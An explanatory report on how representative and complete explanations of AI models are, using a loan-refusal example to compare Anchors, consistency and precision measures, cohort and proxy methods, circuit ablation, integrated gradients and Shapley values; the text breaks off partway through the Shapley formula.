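# Representativeness and completeness of explanations of AI models

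## What it means for an explanation to be representative or complete

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a refusal, a label or the next word. An algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so developers do not write the rule the model follows. The finished model may contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced an output just by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain models using short if-then rules, scores for how much each part of the input mattered, diagrams of the internal parts that produced the output, and sentences that the model itself generates.

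A true explanation of a model's output can still mislead if it doesn't hold for similar inputs or omits some causes of the output. Representativeness is the extent to which an explanation given for one input also holds for similar inputs. Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the causes of the output. Both differ from soundness, which is how much of what the explanation says is true of the model.

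### A loan model with two grounds for refusal

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with high debt or two missed payments and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have only high debt, 100 have only missed payments, 50 have both and 650 have neither, so the model refuses 350. The bank might explain a refusal by saying "your debt is high".

| Applicants | Number | Decision | Is "your debt is high" true? | Does it name every cause? |
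|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt only | 200 | Refused | Yes | Yes |
| Two missed payments only | 100 | Refused | No | No |
| Both | 50 | Refused | Yes | No |
| Neither | 650 | Approved | No | Does not apply |

The explanation is correct and complete for the 200 applicants whose only problem is debt. But anyone who takes it as the bank's general reason for refusing people will be wrong about 100 of the 350 refusals. For the 50 applicants with both problems, the explanation is true but incomplete, so one of them could pay off the debt, apply again and still be refused.

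The explanation's representativeness depends on which inputs count as similar. It holds for every applicant with high debt, but for only 250 of the 350 refused applicants, or 71 per cent. A figure for representativeness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the set of inputs used, and that set can change after the test. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a program that recognises animals, where an explanation that ignores marsupials may be adequate in North America but fail in Australia.

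Completeness also requires specifying what counts as a cause. A letter that mentioned both debt and missed payments would name every input behind the bank's refusals, but it wouldn't explain how the model combines them. A reader could suppose that the model refuses only people who have both, and would then expect 50 refusals instead of 350.

### Where the terms come from

*Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) lists thirteen properties for judging explanations, the last of which is representativeness. The entry concerns whether explanations are representative of the model, and adds only that an explanation may cover the behaviour of the whole model or just a part of it. The wording people usually quote, "How many instances does an explanation cover?", is a paraphrase from *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's online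 textbook. Molnar contrasts Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among its inputs, with the weights of a linear model, which describe every prediction because the model always multiplies each input by the same weight and adds up the results.

The paraphrase turns a loose question about the model into something one can count, though Molnar concedes that it is unclear how to measure some of the properties correctly. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) review 362 papers that propose ways of evaluating explanations. They find the definition vague and complain that it mainly separates local methods, which explain one output, from global methods, which explain the model as a whole. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) add a level between the two, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data.

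The complaint is fair, and the meaning used here is narrower than Molnar's. It concerns what happens when someone applies a local explanation to a cohort, as when the reader of a single refusal letter draws conclusions about the bank. The nearest entry in the 2018 list is a different one, "accuracy", which Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec describe as the ability of an explanation of one decision to generalise to unseen cases.

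In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic, where a system of deduction is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. For explanations, soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each component of the explanation truthfully describes the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. A designer reduces soundness by replacing the system's real reasoning with a simpler imitation, and reduces completeness by showing only some of the real reasoning.

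### Kulesza's music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues investigated which of the two matters more to people trying to understand a system. They built a music recommender from the listening records of about 200,000 Last.fm users. Each participant named five artists. The program found the 15 users with the most similar tastes, took 20 other artists from their records, and chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about properties such as tempo, loudness and key. It then combined the trees' votes and made a playlist of the eight songs with the most confident predictions.

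Seventeen people aged 19 to 34 took part, none with a background in computer science. They listened to their songs with explanations on paper beside them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it. Chance decided which version of the explanations a participant received:

- high soundness and high completeness: a sample of the real trees, all 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence in each song, and a flow chart of the whole process;
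- medium soundness and medium completeness: a single tree that imitated the 100, ten similar listeners and the confidence figure, with no flow chart;
- high soundness and low completeness: the real trees, but only five similar listeners and neither confidence figure nor flow chart;
- low soundness and high completeness: a one-question imitation of the trees, with everything else that the fullest version contained.

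The researchers then scored each participant's mental model, or picture of how the program worked. They subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Participants with the fullest explanations took three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, while most of those with the medium version clustered near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to strike the best balance. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named more of the song properties that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). High soundness alone helped little. The two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others, and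 those who saw the real trees without the fuller context had some of the worst mental models in the study.

The data from Kulesza and colleagues only tentatively support their conclusion that completeness matters more than soundness. The study had 17 participants in four groups, with five people in the medium group and four in each of the others, so one attentive or musically trained participant could change a group's average substantially. Even if the explanations had made no difference, one of the groups would have taken at least three of the top four places by chance about one time in eight.

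The design also limits the possible comparisons. No group received explanations low in both properties, and in the medium group both properties changed together. Only two comparisons isolate a single property: the fullest explanations with the version that lacked completeness, and the fullest with the version that lacked soundness. Each comparison has only four people per group. The researchers described their study as qualitative, and it is most useful as a source of hypotheses and as a demonstration that a designer can vary the two properties separately.

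The study also measured what people understood rather than whether an explanation was complete. The experimenters already knew how complete each explanation was because they had built the recommender and chosen what to leave out. Researchers who study a large neural network don't know in advance what an explanation leaves out.

### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream, and later parts of the model can use whatever earlier parts added to it.

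Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the adding. They are the components of a transformer, and a large model has thousands of them. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name to a later pronoun that refers to it. An MLP block works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

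A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they stay the same whatever text the model receives. Its activations are the numbers its components compute for a particular text, so they vary with the input. An explanation of a single output is largely a claim about which activations led to it.

Researchers test such claims by intervening. In ablation, they switch off a component or replace its activations with a reference value, such as their average over many texts, and see how the output changes. The choice of reference value matters because setting activations to zero can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, in which case the change in output reveals little about what the component normally does. Patching replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of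 Italy is", record one attention head's activations, and insert them into a run on "The capital of France is". If the model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", the head was carrying information about the country. If the answer stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may be carrying the same information.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for some behaviour, such as completing sentences about capitals. To test the proposal, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what is left with the full model. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match.

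A proposed circuit can closely match the full model's outputs and still omit a large part of how the model works. Suppose the bank's loan model were a tiny network with two components, one that responds to high debt and one that responds to missed payments, either of which can trigger a refusal. A researcher proposes the debt component as the circuit and ablates the other. The reduced model refuses 250 of 1,000 applicants, while the full model refuses 350. The two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, even though the proposed circuit lacks one of the model's only two causes of refusal. The reverse experiment reveals the omission more clearly, because when the researcher ablates only the debt component, 150 of the 350 refusals remain, and something outside the proposed circuit must be producing them.

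### Why each property needs its own test

Testing representativeness means applying the same explanation to different inputs, while testing completeness means keeping the input fixed and intervening on the causes, for instance by removing everything the explanation cites and checking whether the output persists. The result of one test doesn't predict the result of the other. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payments, "your debt is high" is complete, though it fails for 100 other refused applicants. For the 50 applicants with both high debt and missed payments, the same explanation is perfectly representative because it is true of all of them, but it is incomplete because it omits the missed payments.

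An explanation can also be complete but unsound. A letter that gave the applicant's debt, missed payments, income and postcode as the reasons for the decision would omit nothing, but half of those reasons would be false. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition: a map that highlights the entire picture as the reason for a label includes every relevant region but is unlikely to be correct. They nevertheless combine correctness and completeness into a single criterion, "fidelity". They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it lacks a key cause or contains an irrelevant one, and that the two faults are hard to evaluate separately in practice.

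In practice, many tests respond to both false claims and omissions, but the two faults call for different remedies. A researcher can delete a false claim, but fixing an omission means searching the model for something nobody has identified. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a reader can examine a claim they doubt but has no hint of where a cause is missing.

In the music study, Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate separately how accurate their explanations were and whether they included all the important information. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even in the groups whose explanations were strong on one property and weak on the other. People given complete but unsound explanations doubted both their accuracy and their completeness. Every participant at some point thought the program used information it did not have, such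 as the tone of the singer's voice, although all of them had a full list of the information it used. Readers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is complete, and so are the impressions researchers form from a few persuasive examples of their own method. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, many studies still rely on such examples.

*Explaining Explanations* (2018) observes that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to follow, while the easiest to follow often have little predictive power. It recommends judging a method by the whole range of trade-offs it offers between accuracy and ease of understanding. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) formalizes part of that observation by proving that no explanation can be both short and completely faithful if the system it explains performs well in a complex environment. The standard is strict,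 since a completely faithful explanation must capture the system's whole behaviour and distinguish it from every other system. The theorem does not rule out a short and complete account of a single output, such as the refusal of an applicant whose only problem is debt. But a brief explanation of a capable model's overall behaviour will omit something, so it is useful to ask what it omits and how much.

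### Words with several meanings

Papers in this field use the same words for different properties, and "completeness" is the least consistent. Sokol and Flach use it for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it, which this report calls representativeness. They reserve "representativeness" for the number of cases that a single explanation covers. *Explaining Explanations* uses "completeness" to mean describing a system's operation accurately, which includes soundness. Dembinsky and colleagues' collection of measures includes one that checks whether the scores assigned to individual inputs add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. The inventors of that rule called it "completeness"; this report calls it the summation property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally verified explanations of neural networks, calls a verifier, the program that checks explanations,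 "complete" if it can certify every valid explanation.

*Why Not?* (2026), which deals with explanations of computer-generated mission plans, uses a definition of completeness that conflicts with the one adopted here. It calls an explanation complete when the cited constraints are together enough to establish the result. It also requires minimality, meaning that no smaller selection of those constraints would be enough. By that standard, an applicant with high debt and two missed payments should be told about either the debt or the missed payments, but not both, since either is enough for a refusal. This is reasonable for engineers who want the shortest valid proof. Someone who wants to know everything the model responded to needs the longer list, and "completeness" on its own always refers to that longer list in what follows.

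The same example shows how completeness differs from "sufficiency". Dasgupta and colleagues call an explanation sufficient to the degree that other inputs to which it applies receive the same output. "Your debt is high" is fully sufficient by this measure, because the model refuses all 250 people with high debt, but it is incomplete for 50 of them. *FAME* uses a stricter, all-or-nothing definition, in which an explanation is sufficient only if no permitted change to the rest of the input can alter the result. This report calls the graded measure precision. It is usually paired with coverage, the share of inputs to which an explanation applies, which here is 250 of the 1,000 applicants.

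"Consistency" has at least four senses. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use it for the degree to which different models trained on the same task yield similar explanations. Sokol and Flach extend it to similar inputs given to one model. Dembinsky and colleagues mean that a method returns the same explanation when run twice on the same input, and they reject the comparison between models because two models can reach the same output by different reasoning. The sense used here comes from Dasgupta and colleagues, who say that inputs with the same explanation should also receive the same output. If the bank told all 250 applicants with high debt that debt was the reason, and told the remaining 100 refused applicants that missed payments were, its explanations would be perfectly consistent, even though 50 people would have heard only half of the reason.

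## How many inputs an explanation covers

In the loan example, the refusal letter's explanation, "your debt is high", implies the rule that the model refuses any applicant with high debt. Anyone who can submit applications and see the decisions can test this rule without looking inside the model. The rule has a coverage of 25 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent.

Now suppose that 400 applicants have a low income and that the model refuses 240 of them. A rule that predicts refusal from low income has wider coverage than the debt rule, at 40 per cent, but its precision is only 60 per cent. It correctly predicts nearly as many refusals as the debt rule, but it also predicts refusal for 160 people whom the model approves.

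| Rule for predicting refusal | Applicants covered | Coverage | Precision | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition (everyone) | 1,000 | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Low income | 400 | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| High debt | 250 | 25% | 100% | 71% |
| Two missed payments | 150 | 15% | 100% | 43% |
| High debt and two missed payments | 50 | 5% | 100% | 14% |

The model doesn't use income. The income rule's precision exceeds the overall refusal rate of 35 per cent only because applicants with low incomes more often have high debt or missed payments. So good precision and coverage don't show that an explanation is sound. If the applicants with overdrafts were exactly those with high debt, the rule "you have an overdraft" would have the same figures in the table as the debt rule.

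### How Anchors grows a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a program that searches for rules of this kind using only a model's inputs and outputs. An anchor is a list of conditions, all true of the input it explains, that keeps the output almost fixed whatever the rest of the input contains. In symbols, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if A is true of x and

precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that A is true of z ] ≥ τ

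where f is the model, z is a random alternative input and τ is a threshold, which Ribeiro and his co-authors set at 95 per cent. Coverage is the probability that A is true of a random alternative.

The program has to generate those alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a model rated the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". To test the anchor, the program keeps those two words and replaces the others with words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For a table of records, it keeps the values used in the rule and fills in the rest of the row from another record.

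The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything. In the loan example, that rule has 100 per cent coverage and 35 per cent precision. The program then forms every rule that adds one condition true of the applicant, estimates the precision of each, keeps the ten most precise and extends those by a further condition. This selection means that precision usually rises as conditions are added. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of the search, describes the rule as turning gradually from a general explanation into a specific one. Whenever candidates pass the threshold, the program saves the one with the widest coverage. It drops any rule that covers less, because adding conditions can never widen a rule's coverage.

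Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for a large model, so the program estimates it from a sample of generated inputs. It concentrates its sampling on the rule that currently looks best and its strongest competitor until it can tell with high confidence which is more precise. The guarantee that a rule meets the threshold is therefore statistical, and it applies to the generated inputs rather than real ones.

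The score can differ greatly depending on whether the inputs are real or constructed. Among real applicants with low incomes, the model refuses 60 per cent. If the program instead writes "low income" into a row and copies the debt and missed payments from a random applicant, it breaks the link between income and debt, and the model refuses only 35 per cent. The lower figure correctly shows that income has no effect on the decision, but the higher one is a better guide for somebody who intends to apply the rule to real people.

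The default implementation for text also departs from the published aim of finding the anchor with the widest coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), it looks for the shortest anchor instead, because coverage takes a lot of computation to measure and requires a collection of documents. Short anchors tend to have wider coverage, but an anchor of one rare word can apply to fewer reviews than an anchor of two common words. *A Sea of Words* (2022) measures a text anchor's coverage as the share of documents that contain all its words, and gives an example of one that appears in 12 per cent of reviews.

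Raising the threshold can greatly reduce coverage for a small gain in precision. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors twice on one person's record from Adult, a set of census records that researchers use to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the rule applied to 7,438 test records and predicted the model's output correctly for 95 per cent of them. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the rule applied to 1,690 records, less than a quarter as many, and was correct for 98 per cent. One condition in the stricter rule was about the statistical weight that the census attaches to a record, which few people would expect to be a reason for a prediction about income.

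### How far the rules reached in tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well anchors would help someone predict a model. They trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets: Adult, records of people released from prison, and loans from the website Lending Club. They generated anchors for one part of the data and applied them to a separate test set. Average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, slightly below the 95 per cent target in the worst cases. Coverage varied much more. The average anchor covered 28.6 per cent of the test set for the logistic regression model of the loans, but 1.1 per cent for the neural network that predicted rearrest.

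The researchers compared anchors with LIME, their own earlier method, which approximates a model near one input by giving each part of the input a weight and adding the weights up. A LIME explanation doesn't specify where the approximation stops working. When a simulated user applied each explanation to the whole test set, precision fell to between 66 and 81 per cent. The researchers then let the simulated user ignore LIME's less confident predictions, using the test answers to choose a cut-off that matched the precision of anchors. Under these conditions, which were generous to LIME, it had wider coverage in some cases and anchors did in others. The advantage of anchors in this test was their explicit scope, since a real user has no way of finding LIME's cut-off.

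An anchor with 5 per cent coverage explains little of a model's behaviour, but several together may explain much more. The same paper describes a greedy procedure for picking a set of anchors. It repeatedly adds the anchor that covers the most inputs not yet covered. For one model of rearrest, random anchors covered 4.8 per cent of the test set on average, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half. In the loan example, two rules would cover every refusal.

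Ribeiro and his co-authors also tested 26 students, who tried to predict a model's outputs for new inputs and could answer "I don't know". On the Adult data, students who had seen one anchor attempted 43 per cent of the cases and got all of them right, while those who had seen one LIME explanation attempted 89 per cent and got about 68 per cent of those right. After a second explanation, students were right in 90 per cent of the cases they attempted with LIME and 87 per cent with anchors. On the rearrest data, students who had seen one explanation were right in about 98 per cent of the cases they attempted with either method, but those with LIME attempted more than twice as many. After a second explanation, the share they got right fell to 73 per cent with LIME and 96 per cent with anchors. These results are better evidence that people can tell when an anchor applies than that anchors always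 lead to more accurate predictions.

An anchor that covers many inputs can expose a fault that no single answer would reveal. When asked what animal was in a photograph of a dog, one model correctly answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the photograph.

Some inputs have no broad anchor. For a man whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 57 per cent, close to the point where the prediction would flip, the program returned a rule with nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status. Such a rule correctly shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to few other people and gives little idea of how the model works. Two anchors that predict different outputs can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and his co-authors consider this unlikely but suggest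 alerting the user, and perhaps raising the threshold, if it happens.

The rule may also depend on chance. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) show five different explanations that one method produced for the same input and the same data, which they attribute to the random generation of artificial examples. They also found that two other rule-based methods, LORE and EXPLAN, created rules that no real record satisfied, because the rules covered regions containing only artificial examples. The coverage measured in one run may therefore be of little use for judging the rule that the next run would return.

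### Consistency and precision

Precision concerns every input of which an explanation is true, while consistency concerns only the inputs that receive it. Dasgupta and colleagues give a formula for each. Let e(x) be the explanation that a method gives for input x, and let x′ be another input drawn at random from the population of interest. Then

consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

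precision at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ ]

Averaging either quantity over all inputs gives a score for the method as a whole.

Consistency and precision can differ sharply. Suppose the bank tells its 240 refused applicants with low incomes that income was the reason, tells the other 110 refused applicants the true reason, and tells the 650 approved applicants that they have neither high debt nor missed payments. Everyone who receives the income explanation has been refused, so consistency is perfect. But the model also approved 160 people with low incomes, so the precision of that explanation is 60 per cent. The average over all 1,000 applicants is still 90.4 per cent, because the other explanations are exact. The overall score can therefore be high even when one explanation is false for everyone who receives it.

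Making each explanation unique is an even easier way to get consistency. If the bank gave each applicant's application number as the reason for the decision, no two applicants would share an explanation, so no two could have the same explanation and different decisions. Consistency would be 100 per cent, and so would precision, because each number is true of only one applicant. But applicants would learn nothing about anyone else from these explanations. The problem shows up in coverage, because each explanation applies to only one applicant in a thousand.

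An outsider with only a sample of inputs can't confirm those perfect scores. To estimate consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues take each input in the sample, find the others with the same explanation, and calculate what share of them received the same output as that input. They then average the results. If no other input in the sample has the same explanation, the estimator counts that input as zero. They estimate precision the same way, but compare each input with the others that its explanation is true of, rather than those that received it.

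They proved that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp[ −(n − 1) q(π) ] )²

for a sample of n inputs. The sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that count as matches for it. The first term shrinks with any larger sample. The second is the cost of explanations that the sample contains once or never, and it shrinks quickly only when explanations recur. If the bank used three truthful explanations, for 25, 10 and 65 per cent of applicants, a sample of 50 would make the sum in brackets less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a different explanation for every applicant, the same sample would leave it close to 1.

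No estimator can avoid the problem entirely. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that there are two explanation methods that give identical explanations on any finite sample, with probability 1, although one has perfect consistency and precision and the other scores 50 per cent on both. For example, a bank with an endless supply of applicants could use serial numbers as explanations. It could give every applicant a different number, or it could give each number to two applicants, one refused and one approved. A finite sample would almost never include both holders of a number, so nobody could tell from the sample which system the bank uses. Verification therefore depends on having a limited number of explanations that each cover many inputs.

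Their experiments show how much this matters at ordinary sample sizes. On movie reviews, a method that highlighted every word had perfect consistency and precision by definition, but both were estimated at zero. Another test used decision trees as both the model and its explanation, so the true scores were again perfect. The estimate was accurate with very few samples for a tree with 64 end points, but took 4,300 samples to reach 90 per cent for a tree with 2,048.

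Two inputs rarely get exactly the same scores from a numerical explanation. SHAP, a popular way of calculating Shapley values, is perfectly consistent in theory, because its scores add up to the model's output minus a fixed constant, so identical scores imply identical outputs. But its estimated consistency on the Adult dataset was 0.02. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. On a dataset of chess positions, the same rounding left the estimate at zero, while keeping only the plus and minus signs raised it to 0.33. Rounding makes it possible to test consistency, but only for the rounded explanation, which no longer has the theoretical guarantee.

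### Why the scores change with the population

All of these measures depend on which inputs the tester draws. Suppose the bank uses the same loan model in another town, where 40 of 1,000 applicants have only high debt, 200 have only missed payments and 10 have both. The debt rule still has 100 per cent precision there because the model has not changed. But its coverage falls from 25 to 5 per cent, and it accounts for only 50 of the 250 refusals, or 20 per cent, down from 71 per cent. The income rule is less stable, because its precision also depends on how income and debt are correlated in each town.

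A change of population can also change which explanation method scores best. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult dataset into two groups, one with a larger share of the lower earners and the other with a larger share of the higher earners, and estimated the consistency of four methods on each. Anchors scored highest in one group (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89). They advise checking an explanation method on the population it will serve before deploying it. That advice applies again whenever the population shifts.

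### The most general rule without exceptions

A precision threshold of 95 per cent allows some exceptions, whereas the conditions in a logical explanation guarantee the output. *FAME* uses this stricter standard of sufficiency. Sampled inputs and outputs can disprove such a guarantee, but they can prove it only if they include every permitted input, so a proof normally requires access to the model itself.

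The usual way to shorten a logical explanation is to delete conditions until removing any more would lose the guarantee. The result may still be needlessly narrow. Suppose that 30 of the loan applicants are bankrupt and that bankruptcy always involves high debt. For one of them, "you are bankrupt" guarantees refusal and can't be any shorter, but it applies only to those 30. "Your debt is high" also guarantees refusal and is just as short, and it applies to 250 applicants, including those 30.

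A coverage-based logical explanation must be a guaranteed rule such that no other guaranteed rule for the same input covers everything it covers and more. Here that requirement rules out the narrower answer, bankruptcy, in favor of high debt, which is also the condition the model uses. The comparison assumes that every permitted applicant who is bankrupt also has high debt. If this were only a pattern in the bank's records, the model might approve a bankrupt applicant with low debt, so "you are bankrupt" would not guarantee rejection.

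A general explanation can still be incomplete. For an applicant with both high debt and missed payments, the debt rule covers 250 people and the missed-payments rule covers 150, but neither group contains the other. Both rules meet the definition, and a program that returns only one omits a cause. Choosing the rule with the larger count would always omit the missed payments. A rule could cover every refusal by joining the two conditions with "or", but for a complicated model the most general such rule would amount to restating the model's whole refusal policy. Anchors and most similar methods therefore use only conditions joined by "and".

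"Coverage" can also mean the share of inputs for which a method returns any explanation at all. Dembinsky and colleagues include coverage in this sense among their seven criteria for judging explanations, separately from fidelity. A method that returns no explanation for difficult inputs has low coverage in this sense, even if the explanations it does return apply widely. Anchors can explain every input because it can always fall back on a rule that lists all of the input's features, but some of its explanations apply to almost no other inputs.

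### Building explanations for groups

A method can look for groups of inputs that share an explanation, instead of explaining one input and then checking how far the explanation extends. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. In its example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have the disease. Averaged over all patients, age matters more than family history, but this average doesn't describe any of three groups of patients well. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, neither matters for older patients, and only age matters for the rest.

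The obvious approach is to calculate every patient's scores, group similar ones and average each group. Meng and her co-authors object that many attribution methods compare a patient with a background sample drawn from the whole population, so the model's behaviour outside a group affects the scores inside it. Their program therefore recalculates the scores as the groups change:

1. It picks a few inputs at random as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest centre.
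2. It calculates each input's attributions using only members of the same group as background, and takes the group average as the group's explanation.
3. It adds or removes centres to find groups whose members have similar attributions, while still assigning each input to its nearest centre.
4. It repeats the calculation and regrouping until the fit stops improving, then starts again from other random centres and keeps the best result.

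The fit is the average squared distance between an input's own attributions and those of its group, plus a penalty for using more groups than the user asked for. The third step is called supervised clustering because it groups inputs by position and evaluates the groups by a second quantity, here the attributions. Grouping by attributions alone could put very different patients together because their attributions happened to match, and nobody could then describe who belonged to the group.

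The researchers tested CohEx with four groups each on the artificial patients, hourly bicycle rentals in Washington and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On the rentals, its groups fitted clearly better than those of three other methods, with a penalty of 0.32 against 0.48 for the next best. On the digits, the top two methods nearly tied, with CohEx at 1.31 against 1.33 and large variation between runs. On the patients, one other method scored slightly better. CohEx had its clearest advantage in a test that replaced some of the model's outputs outside a group with random ones, which should leave the group's explanation unchanged. On the rentals, CohEx's explanations changed about a fifth as much as those of the best other method.

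The groups changed from one run to the next. Meng and colleagues ran CohEx repeatedly on the same data and compared the resulting groups on a scale where 100 per cent means identical groups and zero means no more agreement than chance. CohEx scored 41 per cent for the patients, 44 for the rentals and 33 for the digits, while a competitor that divides the data with a decision tree scored 100 for both the rentals and the digits. A person could therefore be placed in a different group, and get a different explanation, each time the program ran.

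Their measure of fit uses the inputs that formed the groups, so it does not show how well a group's explanation would suit a new input. It also compares attributions only with each other, so the fit would be perfect even if a method gave every member of a group the same wrong scores. The measure shows how well an average represents the individual explanations, but not whether those explanations describe the model, which requires separate evidence.

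### Letting a few local models stand for many

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) comes closer to supplying that evidence, because it judges explanations by how well they predict the model's output for inputs they were not built to explain. It starts from local explanations that can make predictions, such as a simple linear formula that imitates the model around one input. Many of these formulas turn out to be interchangeable, so the paper's program, ExplainReduce, looks for a small set of "proxies" that can replace the rest.

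It first generates several hundred local models and records the error of every one on every training input. An input counts as covered if at least one proxy predicts the model's output for it with an error no greater than a tolerance ε:

coverage of the set = share of inputs whose smallest error among the proxies is ≤ ε

The program then adds proxies one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves coverage, average error or an equal mixture of the two. This method does not always find the best set, but when the aim is coverage, it achieves at least 63 per cent of the best coverage possible with the same number of proxies. In practice, the results were close to the optimum.

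This definition of coverage is lenient because it counts an input as covered if any proxy in the set fits it. In the loan example, one proxy could predict refusal for every applicant and another could predict approval. One of them would be right about each applicant, so the pair would have 100 per cent coverage but explain nothing. A useful set also needs a way to tell which proxy applies to an input without knowing the model's output.

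The tests on new data are therefore stronger evidence. Seppäläinen and colleagues used twelve datasets, half with numerical outputs and half with categories, ranging from about 2,000 used cars to 266,000 simulated particle collisions. The models included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. For each unseen input, the program found the most similar training input and used the proxy assigned to it. In most of the datasets, about five proxies predicted the model's outputs at least as accurately as the full set of 500 local explanations. Adding more proxies helped little, and proxies chosen at random did worse.

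Some of this accuracy may come from the matching step. Even the two empty proxies in the loan example would predict well on new applicants if similar applicants usually received the same decision. But the proxies also matched the researchers' expectations on two datasets where they knew what to expect. On an artificial dataset made from four groups of points, each with its own linear formula, the program recovered four formulas close to the originals and assigned most test points to the correct one. On the particle collisions, the weights that four proxies gave to the properties of each collision agreed with the physics.

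On the Adult dataset, a single linear formula for the whole population predicted the model's outputs on new records more accurately than the full set of local explanations did. On the training records, however, the local explanations had the smaller error, and the single formula came within the tolerance for only about 60 per cent of people. A likely reason is that the local explanations were good but the matching step often chose the wrong one for a new person. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that they choose proxies without considering where the inputs each one covers lie, so those inputs may be scattered and hard to describe.

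Anchors avoids that difficulty because each rule defines which inputs it covers, though a rule may cover very few. CohEx also defines the boundaries of its groups, but they change from run to run. All three methods sort inputs by the model's outward behaviour, so the model may still use different internal parts to produce the same output for two inputs that share an explanation.

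## Whether the cited inputs account for the whole output

You can't tell from coverage and precision that "your debt is high" leaves out a cause for the 50 applicants who also have two missed payments. There are two main ways to check whether the cited inputs account for all of one decision. One is to give every input a share of the output and see whether the shares add up to the output. The other is to delete the cited inputs and run the model again.

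### Shares that add up to the output

Scoring an input by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, can fail to credit an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the only input gets no credit.

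Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which is a reference input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

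The match is no accident. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of the rates due to the separate inputs, so adding up all the changes from one end to the other gives the total:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues describe this summation property as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and consider it especially useful when the output's numeric value matters, as with an insurance premium. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the property also gives meaning to a score's size and sign, so a score of −0.2 means that the input lowered the output by 0.2.

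Shapley values have the same property but no gradients. In the baseline version, which *Why Groups Matter* (2024) sets beside integrated gradients, every input starts at its baseline value and the program switches them to their real values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

SHᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

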